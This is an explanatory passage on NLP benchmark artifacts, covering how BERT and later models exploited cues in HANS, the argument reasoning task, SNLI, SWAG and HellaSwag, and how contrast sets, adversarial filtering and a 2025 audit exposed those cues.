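To see whether BERT had just memorized the templates, they left some of them out of the added data and tested on those. BERT did well on new cases that depended on adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly". But when the added data had only non-entailed passives, it got every entailed passive wrong, though it had got them all right before. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed". On a separate dataset of comparisons between animals, the added training raised accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%.

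### A hundred training runs, one test score

The BERT figures above come from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

On the matched MultiNLI development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On subject–object swaps, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy varied less on the pairs where the other two heuristics are wrong, with top scores of 14% and 24%.

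Several rules fit MultiNLI about equally well, and which one a model learned depended on chance events in training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. The runs that did well on the overlap items and the runs that did badly had settled in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights, so they had found different solutions rather than noisy versions of the same one.

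A result from one run is thus weak evidence about a type of model. Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, still warn that a "lucky" starting point for the classifier can give a misleadingly high score. Even three runs may be too few. In *UNMASK* (2026), normally trained BERT models averaged 9.5% accuracy over three runs on the overlap pairs where the heuristic is wrong, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Their accuracy on HANS as a whole was 52%, and the paper's best method for making BERT discount cues raised it to 65%.

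### An argument test that fell to chance

Each item in the dataset from *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) has a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that might link the reason to the claim. The system has to pick the correct warrant. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The incorrect one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

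The task seems to need a fair amount of knowledge about the world, and all but one of the systems in a 2018 competition scored 60% or less, with chance at 50%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised when BERT reached 77%. People without training in the task averaged 79.8%. (The 77% was the best of 20 runs. The median was 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn at all, probably because the training set has only 1,210 items.)

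The strongest cue they found was the word "not". They described a cue with two numbers. Its coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity is how often, in those items, the warrant with the word is the right one:

coverage = items with the word in exactly one warrant ÷ all items

productivity = those items where that warrant is right ÷ items with the word in exactly one warrant

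Across the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Picking the warrant with "not" whenever possible and guessing otherwise would therefore score 0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 57%. On the test set alone, where the productivity is 52%, this strategy would score below 52%, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. BERT must have combined many cues, and Niven and Kao found that it relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

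When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run scored 71.2%, compared with 77.0% on the full input. Since chance is 50%, the warrants-only model kept (71.2 − 50) ÷ (77.0 − 50), or 79%, of the above-chance accuracy. Niven and Kao argued that cues explain all of BERT's score, because the best run improved by about four points when the reason was added to the warrants and by about two when the claim was added, which together account for the remaining six points. This argument is not very convincing, because gains from separately trained models need not add up. The median run also got worse with the extra text, falling from 67.5% to 57.4% with the reason and 50.3% with the claim.

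Their other experiment gives much stronger evidence. The wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes that warrant the right answer. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant about all search engines redirecting to Google becomes correct. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that every warrant is right once and wrong once. A model that uses only the warrants must then score 50%. BERT's best run scored 53.3%, and its median score was 50.5%.

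Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension." That is about right for the models they trained, since even a modest ability to connect warrants with claims should have lifted the score clearly above 50%. But the result doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task from better data. According to the paper's text, the models were trained on the original items, where the warrants alone were enough for a good score, although the caption to the results describes mirrored training data. Niven and Kao also mention that models trained on mirrored items scored above chance, which they attribute to other cues linking claims and warrants.

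*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, the paper that introduced the dataset, came close to identifying the problem. It reports that models did no better than guessing when mirrored items were added to their training set. The mirrored items had removed the cues that made it possible to solve the task from words and phrases alone, but the paper interpreted the result as a sign that the task could not be solved that way.

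### Editing an item so that its answer changes

Few datasets include mirrored versions of their items, and a challenge set like HANS uses new sentences that differ from the original data in many ways besides the cue. Editing an existing item gives a closer comparison because the rest of the item can stay the same. Winograd's twin sentences are an older form of the same idea.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit SNLI pairs only as much as needed to make a different label apply. Some edits changed only the premise and others only the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise described a girl with a tennis ball in her left pocket, which entailed the hypothesis "A girl with a tennis ball in her pocket." A worker deleted the pocket from the premise, which changed the label from entailment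 to neutral. Three other workers checked each new pair.

Editing the premise is the stricter test, because the label changes while the hypothesis keeps all its cues. Each hypothesis is paired with two new premises, one for each of the labels it did not have before. A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer for all three pairs. If it labeled the original pair correctly, it will be wrong on both new pairs, and if it was wrong before, it will be right on exactly one of them. A hypothesis-only network that scored 69.0% on the original pairs should therefore score half of the remaining 31%, or 15.5%, on the new ones, and it scored 15.4%.

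BERT, trained on all of SNLI with both sentences, scored 90.4% on the original pairs but 54.3% on those with new premises. It clearly used the premises, since ignoring them would have put its score nearer 15%. But the 36-point drop suggests that the wording of the hypothesis often influenced its answers more than the premise did. Some of the drop may have come from the edited pairs being harder, which can't be ruled out because Kaushik and colleagues did not report human accuracy on them.

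BERT scored 74.3% on pairs with edited hypotheses. This is a weaker test, because an editor who rewrites a hypothesis as a contradiction may well add a word such as "no", so the cue changes along with the label. The hypothesis-only network still scored 53.2% on these pairs.

The same researchers had workers rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones. A simple word-based classifier's accuracy dropped from 80.0% on the original reviews to 51.0% on the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. It had learned, for instance, to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. BERT, trained on the same 1,700 reviews, dropped only from 87.4% to 82.2%, so a cue that one model depends on may matter little to another. BERT's accuracy also fell far less on the reviews than on SNLI.

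Edited pairs can also go into the training data. BERT scored 64.6% on new premises after training on 8,300 pairs that included edited ones, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was lower, at 73.5% against 77.8%. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple editing patterns change only some of the features that determine a label, and the model learns little about the rest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* used a language model instead of workers to write the new premises.

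Reweighting the training data can also reveal whether a model was using cues. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained the DIIN network on MultiNLI and tested it on JOCI, a dataset where MultiNLI's hypothesis cues are slightly misleading. It scored 41.2%. When they made the cues less useful by giving more weight to training items whose hypotheses pointed to the wrong label, accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points on JOCI, depending on the settings, and fell on MultiNLI. Weakening the cues should have made little difference if DIIN had not been using them.

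### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, argued that the makers of a dataset should edit its test items themselves. The makers know what the test is supposed to measure, and editing takes one to three minutes per item for most datasets. Their edits are small and usually change the right answer. For example, a sentence says that an officer's career followed a normal path *once* NASA had picked her as an astronaut, and the question is which event came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the answer. An item and its edited versions make up a contrast set.

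The editors did not use a model to choose the changes, because that would tailor the set to one model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model on each. For four of the datasets, they also tested people, using team members who had not written the items.

| Dataset | Model, original → edited | People, original → edited | Model right on the whole set |
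|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 → 84.2 | 94.3 → 93.9 | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 → 85.7 | 91.5 → 90.3 | 78.8% |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5 → 55.4 | 95.2 → 88.4 | 29.9% |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7 → 32.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 | 17.6% |

The models' scores fell more than people's did on all four datasets. On Quoref, though, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so nearly half of the model's drop could be because the edited questions were harder. The last column counts a set as correct only if the model answers the original and every edited version correctly. This gets harder as a set grows, so the figures are not comparable between datasets.

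The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. Many of DROP's questions ask which of two events came first, and in the original data the events usually appear in the same order in the question and the passage. The model scored 47.3 on questions where the editors changed this order, and 67.5 on questions they made harder by adding reasoning steps. This suggests that difficulty was not the main cause of the drop.

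Another clear case involved a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". When tested on pairs of original and edited sentences like these, the parser got both right 17.3% of the time, although a parser of the same design had scored 95.7% on the field's standard test. It seemed to have a fixed preference for each combination of words, whatever came after "with".

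A good score on a contrast set is less informative than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues note that the sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model does not follow the right rule near that item, but no set can include every possible edit, so a model that passes might still fail on one that was left out.

### Cues that a partial-input baseline misses

A baseline given only the premise would immediately find the pattern in Feng and colleagues' dataset with a label in place of each premise. They therefore built a second dataset that defeats both premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Other premise codes pair with B, D and F in different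 ways, so neither word alone gives any information about the label. A model given both sentences can get every label from the code words without any inference.

They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong, which would count as Hard in a split like Gururangan and colleagues'. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people near a camera in SNLI captions are often smiling at it.

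Feng and colleagues regard this as an artifact, because no person would think that "camera" contradicts a crying boy. The example is debatable, since people tend to smile for cameras and the noun therefore gives a little evidence about the scene. A single noun can also show what a premise is about. Some of the 15% may therefore reflect weak but legitimate inference, but the experiment still shows that Hard items contain simple patterns.

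### Keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to expose weaknesses in NLI datasets and models, repeated Feng and colleagues' warning about low partial-input scores. But it still said that a high partial-input score suggests models learn to exploit the cues. Srikanth and Rudinger tested that inference directly.

The researchers started with RoBERTa models that scored 70% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They selected test-set pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote the premises of 300 pairs to change the label. In one pair, the original premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding her ox in a desert. The new premise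 describes her sitting on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The figures are RoBERTa's accuracy when given both sentences, on 50 pairs for each change of label. They average 73%. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer, now wrong, on every pair it had originally labeled correctly. The word-counting classifier, which was also given the premise, scored 16%, partly because of how Srikanth and Rudinger chose the pairs.

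They ran the same test on 300 items from a related dataset, in which a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored about 75% on edited items and 82% on the ordinary test set.

These results show that training on a dataset full of cues need not produce a model that ignores the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger also conclude that the models are not overgeneralizing from artifacts, which is harder to accept. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 91% to 73% on the edited pairs, and was only 42% on those changed from neutral to entailment. RoBERTa often failed to recognize that a previously neutral hypothesis was now entailed, even though the new premise supplied the missing detail. Ambiguous items explain part of the drop. The second researcher, who labeled the edited SNLI pairs without seeing the intended answers, agreed with the first on roughly 85% of them, based on the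 reported agreement statistic.

The premise edits by Kaushik and colleagues also lowered accuracy, and by more. BERT scored 54% on them, compared with 73% for RoBERTa in the other experiment, but the models, the editors and the choice of pairs all differed. In both experiments the model did far better than the hypothesis alone would allow and far worse than on the original test. Neither result shows how much of the original score came from cues, because the cues usually help on the original test but mostly point to a wrong label on the edited pairs.

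In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues used a test that needed no hand-written edits. Tsuchiya had blanked out the premise, but that gives a model a kind of input it never saw in training, so the team replaced each premise with one from another item. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They ran this test on ten datasets covering inference, paraphrase, reading comprehension and questions about images.

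Models did not always rely on the cues, even in datasets where a partial-input baseline did well. How much they relied on them depended mainly on the dataset. This conclusion is more cautious than Srikanth and Rudinger's and rests on a much wider range of data, but the test is easier to pass. A model could detect that two sentences are about different things without being able to determine what follows from either. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, learned each task from a few worked examples in its prompt. The least expected result was that, with more examples, it became more accurate on the ordinary test items but changed its answer less often when the premise changed.

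## SWAG and HellaSwag: wrong endings chosen to fool a model, from 2018

Challenge sets and edited items reveal cues in existing datasets. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tried to keep cues out while building *SWAG* (2018), a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption and the first words of the next, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", followed by four ways to finish the sentence. The right answer is the real continuation, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys." One of the wrong answers is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll."

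A language model generated the wrong endings, so the habits of hurried crowd workers could not shape them. But people wrote the right endings, so a model being tested could use any difference between human and machine writing to identify the answer.

### The filtering loop

To remove such differences, the team invented adversarial filtering, which starts with far more wrong endings than the dataset will need.

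1. A language model writes 1,023 different endings for each item. Nine of them serve as the item's first wrong endings, and the rest stay in reserve.
2. A program splits the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. A classifier learns from the 80% to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the other 20%, the program looks for wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. It swaps up to two per item for reserve endings that get higher scores than the ones they replace.
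5. The program makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifier's accuracy settles.

As an example with invented scores, the classifier gives the real piano ending 0.6, where a higher score means "more likely to be real". The ending about the doll gets only 0.2, so it is easy to spot as fake. The program replaces it with a reserve ending, "smiles with someone as the music plays", which gets 0.7.

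The new split in each round matters because it keeps the classifier from training on the items it is about to score. The classifier can therefore identify a wrong ending only through patterns that carry over from other items, such as cues. If the loop works, a classifier of the same type will do badly on any training-test split of the finished dataset.

The SWAG classifier combined four models, all designed to pick up style:

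- a small neural network that saw the lengths of the texts and how predictable the language model found them
- a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order
- a convolutional network, which looked at runs of two to five words
- an LSTM (a network that reads words in order) that saw only the 100 most common words, with part-of-speech tags in place of the others

The accuracy of the combined classifier fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Fooling the first model alone was not enough to lower it. The team deliberately did not filter out another kind of giveaway, events that are unlikely in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose.

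Each crowd worker then saw a caption with its real ending and five machine-written endings that had survived the filter, picked the best two, and marked endings as likely, unlikely or gibberish. Workers ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time. The team kept those items but removed any machine-written ending that the worker had ranked best or called gibberish. The dataset cost about $23,000, or 20 cents per question.

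Five workers voting together answered 88% of a sample of SWAG questions correctly. The best model scored 59.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. It combined ESIM, an inference network, with ELMo, a pre-trained model that represents words in context. The fastText classifier, which had labeled 67% of SNLI correctly without the premises, scored 29.0% on SWAG, and the team took this as a sign that the dataset had few lexical biases.

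Less reassuringly, another of their baselines, an LSTM with ELMo given only the endings, scored 42.9%. Its retained share is (42.9 − 25) ÷ (59.2 − 25), or 52%, about the same as for MultiNLI, whose makers did no filtering. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, since their filter checked only style, and mostly in the second sentence.

### How BERT solved SWAG

Within months, BERT scored over 86% on SWAG, almost as high as people. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how by training and testing BERT-Large, the larger version of the model, on copies of SWAG with some of the information removed.

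| What BERT saw | Accuracy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% | 100% |
| Endings only | 74.8% | 81% |
| Endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% | 57% |

Shuffling the words in each ending lowered BERT's accuracy by less than 10 points when it still had the context. With shuffled endings and no context, BERT still scored slightly higher than ESIM with ELMo did on complete questions.

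BERT needed only 64 training examples to beat the score ESIM reached with the full training set, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are "rapid surface learners" that mostly pick up a dataset's statistical quirks during fine-tuning.

The table is good evidence that many questions could be answered from the endings alone. Like other partial-input baselines, it is weaker evidence about how BERT used complete questions. Some endings can also be ruled out by common knowledge rather than style. One wrong ending in SWAG has a cook who "stirs the dough into a kite", which anyone who knows about dough can reject without the context. Shuffling the words does not remove this clue, because "dough" and "kite" are still an odd pair.

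The SWAG paper had already reported signs of this. When workers were asked why the right ending was better than a wrong one that ESIM had chosen, about a third of the time they said that the wrong ending was implausible in any context or badly formed. A model that was better at recognizing absurd sentences would thus have scored higher on SWAG even without reading the context.

### Why the filter missed the traces

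*HellaSwag*'s explanation is that SWAG's language model generated text too poor for any filter to fix. To test this, Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT-Large as the classifier and endings from two different language models. BERT's accuracy never fell to chance on endings from SWAG's original model, settling at roughly 75%, but it dropped below 30% on endings from GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name.

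The filter can only choose among the endings it has, so if all 1,023 candidates for an item have some feature that BERT can recognize, swapping one for another doesn't make the item harder for BERT. SWAG's original stylistic classifiers couldn't detect these features. Their accuracy fell to nearly chance while the features remained, which showed only that the dataset was hard for those classifiers.

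### HellaSwag: a better writer and a stronger filter

For HellaSwag, the team used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. They kept SWAG's captions of YouTube clips, dropped the film descriptions, and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. In one WikiHow item, a wrong ending is grammatical and on topic but gives drivers the dangerous advice to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

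The filter worked less well on longer endings. On WikiHow, BERT's accuracy settled at about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because a longer text gives the model writing it more chances to make a noticeable mistake. People also have more chances to notice a mistake in a longer ending, so the team compromised on two sentences, which they called a "Goldilocks" zone, where the endings look ridiculous to people but often fool the best models.

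The video-caption endings were too short for the filter to work well. They averaged 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 41 for WikiHow endings. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the captions, about chance, but people scored only 60%. On WikiHow, BERT scored 41.1% and people 93.5%. The filter keeps machine-written endings that fool BERT, whether they do so because they have no traces of machine writing or because they are perfectly good endings. The second kind seems to have been common among the short endings.

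People therefore had to repair the caption items. Workers saw the real ending alongside five machine-written ones, and the team replaced any of the five that seemed realistic. After several rounds, the team kept only the 25,000 caption items with the clearest answers, and human accuracy on them reached 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, to 51.7% on the final test captions, because removing the wrong endings that most resembled real ones made the questions easier for the model as well as fairer.

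HellaSwag had 70,000 questions, including 45,000 from WikiHow. People scored 95.6%, BERT-Large 47.3%, GPT 41.7%, ESIM with ELMo 33.3% and fastText 31.6%. Half of the test questions came from activities or topics not in the training set, and BERT scored about five points lower on these than on the others.

BERT's low score on HellaSwag partly reflects its role as the filter, because the program kept endings that BERT got wrong. But the other models also did badly, including ESIM with ELMo, which had no part in the filtering and whose accuracy was 26 points lower than on SWAG. Critics have also raised broader objections to this kind of filtering.

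In one item, an article advises students to blame technology for unfinished homework. The real continuation is that most people, including teachers, have had technical problems. BERT gave this ending a probability of 29% and gave 62% to an incoherent one about flying at high speed on a plane with a failing laptop. Zellers and colleagues think BERT was matching words to the theme of technology.

They also trained BERT on SWAG and tested it on HellaSwag. It scored 34.6%, about 12 points below a BERT trained on HellaSwag itself, and only 28% on the WikiHow items. They concluded that solving SWAG had hardly required learning general common sense. The result fits that conclusion but can't establish it, because the SWAG-trained model had never trained on how-to articles and was also tested on wrong endings that had fooled BERT. A BERT trained on HellaSwag scored 69% on SWAG's film descriptions,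 a kind of text missing from HellaSwag, so something it had learned did carry over, whether common sense or an ability to recognize machine-written text.

### The forecast of a billion GPU-hours

Zellers and colleagues estimated that, with no improvement in algorithms or hardware, reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take 10⁹ hours of pre-training on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card of the time, or more than 100,000 years. They plotted the accuracy of existing models against the computing time used to pre-train them, converted to hours on that card, and extended the trend line.

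HellaSwag's creators had some reason to expect the dataset to last. In one experiment, they filtered WikiHow endings with BERT-Base and tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The larger model did better than BERT-Base but, at 63%, was still far from solving the task.

The leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept until November 2024 shows how quickly scores rose.

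| Date | Model | All | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| July 2019 | Grover-Mega | 75.4% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
| March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (base model) | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| | People | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

RoBERTa's entry came about two months after BERT's and closed more than three quarters of the gap between BERT and human performance. RoBERTa had much the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text. The trend line should have accounted for this kind of change, so the forecast was already inaccurate that summer.

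Other groups reported higher scores elsewhere. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reported 93.9% for an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model trained on several common-sense datasets. In October 2022, *Task Compass*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reported 95.94% on the test set, just above the human score. Human accuracy was measured on a sample of only 400 questions, with a margin of error of about two points either way, so the result is best read as a tie.

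The 2022 system averaged three models, and its main version had 567 million parameters. The researchers started from DeBERTa-V3-Large, a public pre-trained model, and trained it further on eight A100 graphics cards. They made up to six passes over at most 10,000 examples from each of 40 datasets. This extra training made little difference on HellaSwag, where the same starting model scored 95.1% on the validation set (another held-out part of the data) after fine-tuning on HellaSwag alone.

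The paper does not report how much computation pre-training DeBERTa took, so the total is unknown. About 30,000 hours passed between May 2019 and October 2022, so using a billion GPU-hours in that time would have required about 33,000 of the 2019 cards running continuously. A model of this size almost certainly used a tiny fraction of that.

Strictly, this does not refute the forecast, because the forecast was for unchanged algorithms and DeBERTa changed both the network's design and its pre-training. The estimate still poorly predicted how long the benchmark would last, because it extended a trend line from a few weak models to an accuracy about twice as high as any of them had reached.

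Zellers and colleagues recognized that a future model might also succeed on HellaSwag by picking up new spurious patterns. If that happened, they proposed using that model as the filter for a new dataset. A score of 95% therefore would not have convinced them that the task was solved.

### WikiHow pages in the training data

BERT-Large did worse on WikiHow than on the video captions, but every later model in the table did much better on WikiHow. GPT-4 scored higher than people on WikiHow and lower than them on the captions. One possible reason is contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. The right endings appear on WikiHow's public web pages and the wrong ones don't, so a model that has memorized a page has an advantage.

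*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, compared scores on test items that overlapped with the training data and items that did not. The overlap appeared to raise scores on only two tests, HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. The model with 70 billion parameters seemed to gain more than the one with 7 billion.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English language models, searched the public training data of OLMo 2 for the WikiHow items. It looked for the last sentence of each context followed by the right ending, and found at least one exact match for 19% of the items. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 76.7% on the matched items and 72.4% on all WikiHow items.

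Exact copies can explain only about one point of the WikiHow score, which would have been about 71.4% if the model had done no better on the matched items than on the rest. The same model scored 59.7% on the video captions, so most of the 13-point gap between the two sources must have other causes. Training on thousands of other WikiHow pages may help a model recognize the site's style, and the longer endings may contain more mistakes for a good model to detect. *Gaperon* leaves open whether leakage explains the gaps or whether stronger models are better at WikiHow items.

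### The 2025 audit

Researchers continued to use HellaSwag to compare small models and choose training data. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), for example, models the size of the smallest GPT-2 learned faster from web text after researchers removed low-quality lines, as measured by their HellaSwag scores, which ended at about 31%. The fastText classifier had scored 31.6% in 2019 with the advantage of training on HellaSwag's own questions, so a higher score at that level does not necessarily mean more common sense.

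In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for defects in all 10,042 questions in the validation set. Most people use this set because the answers to the test set are private.

| Defect | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
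| Another ending as good as the official one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Official answer not the best | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| All endings implausible | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

In HellaSwag, GPT wrote only the wrong endings, and people wrote the captions used as contexts. The audit nevertheless attributes the bad grammar of the caption items to GPT.

Some of these rates look too high. If 31.3% of the caption items really had a second ending as good as the official one, people would have to guess on those items and would miss about half of them, which would limit their score to about 84%. They scored 94.0% on the test captions, so Claude probably rated some endings as equally good when people can tell them apart.

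HellaSwag's wrong endings were meant to seem ridiculous to people, so the high rate of nonsensical ones is no surprise. This worked until models could recognize nonsense. They could then easily reject many wrong endings without the context, as in SWAG.

### Why an unchanged answer is not the same as a correct one

Chizhov and colleagues tested this by deleting the context and leaving only the endings, plus the first words of the final sentence in most caption items. They used existing language models, without training any for the purpose, and measured how probable the words of each ending were, on average, under each model. The most probable ending counted as the model's answer. They also tested two larger models by listing the four endings and asking for a number.

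On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same without the context. The figure was similar for most of the smaller models when "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, replaced the context. Chizhov and colleagues concluded that the question does not decide the answer in about 68% of cases and that HellaSwag does not accurately measure common-sense reasoning.

The 68% includes answers that were wrong both times. The results for four of the models, all scored by the probability of the endings, show how much this matters.

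| Model | Same answer both times | Same answer, and wrong | Right with context | Right without context | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 71% | 39% | 46% | 37% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 26% | 62% | 47% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 12% | 84% | 62% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 74% | 9% | 87% | 65% | 65% |

Pythia and Qwen both kept 71% of their answers, but more than half of Pythia's unchanged answers were wrong, compared with about a sixth of Qwen's. Pythia often preferred the same wrong ending whatever came before it, so its 71% is a poor guide to whether the endings give away the right answers. Its accuracy without the context is a better guide, and that was only 12 points above chance.

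Two accurate sets of answers will also agree often because both are usually right. Qwen was right on 84% of the questions with the context and 62% without it. If the two results were independent, Qwen would be right both times on 52% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer by chance on about another 2%. The expected agreement is therefore 54%, compared with the 71% observed. Even where the answer stays the same, the model may have used the context when it had it, since the context and the wording of the ending can point to the same answer.

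The retained shares are still high, and they may understate how much the endings alone reveal about the correct answer, because a classifier trained only on endings could learn cues that these models did not use. The shares also depend on how the model gives its answer. When OLMo 2 had to choose a number from a list, it scored 86% with the context and 50% without it, which lowered its retained share from 65% to 41%. Qwen's share rose slightly, to 67%.

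The researchers argue that memorized test items can't be the main reason for the agreement, since many wrong answers also stayed the same. They identified ending length as one simple cue. Llama 3.2 scored 72% when the right ending was the longest of the four and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest. Models tend to assign a higher average probability per word to longer texts, so this way of scoring can favor long endings.

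In another count, ten models were given the questions without the context. All ten chose the right ending on 18% of the questions, which would happen on about one question in a million with random guessing. At least one model was right on 75% of the questions, compared with the 94% expected from ten independent guesses. The models were therefore making many of the same choices, both right and wrong.

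Chizhov and colleagues then released a corrected subset, GoldenSwag. They removed questions with bad grammar, several good answers, a doubtful official answer or large differences in length. They also removed any remaining question that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the context. This left 1,525 of the 10,042 questions, 98% of them from WikiHow. When given the full question, the larger models scored higher on this subset than on the original set, and the smaller ones scored lower.

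Without the context, the smaller models did worse than chance on GoldenSwag. This is partly a product of the last step, which removed questions because those same models got them right. That step is another form of adversarial filtering, closer to AFLite, a later method that deletes easy items instead of replacing their wrong endings. A score below chance means the wording of the remaining endings tends to mislead these particular models.

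### Reworded questions

*HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) kept the context of HellaSwag items but changed the form of the question. It tested 41 language models on seven kinds of variants, including some that depended on a negation. Failing a variant doesn't show that a model answered the original item from cues, because a negation or an unfamiliar format can cause mistakes even when the model can predict what happens next in the scene.

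The project also built a Chinese version of HellaSwag. The wrong endings were screened to prevent items with more than one right answer, and human annotators then picked the most confusing endings. Claude 3.5 still scored 94% on the Chinese questions and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 92%, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 65%.

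## Winograd schemas: a test meant to resist word statistics, 2011 to 2019

SWAG and HellaSwag used a program to find and remove cues. Some years earlier, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, had proposed a test whose question format was meant to stop most cues from working.

### An alternative to the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a machine should count as thinking if an interrogator could not tell it from a person in a long typed conversation. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) objects that this test rewards deception, because a machine has to invent personal details, such as a height and a childhood, to pass. Conversation also makes it easy to dodge questions. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of Turing's test, the winning programs filled their five minutes with jokes and canned small talk.

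They also considered recognizing textual entailment, a forerunner of NLI, but thought it relied on an unclear notion of entailment. For example, most people who read that stolen goods including Munch's "The Scream" had been found would agree that the painting is worth more than $1,000, although this doesn't strictly follow. By contrast, a question about what a pronoun refers to has one clear answer, which a program can mark.

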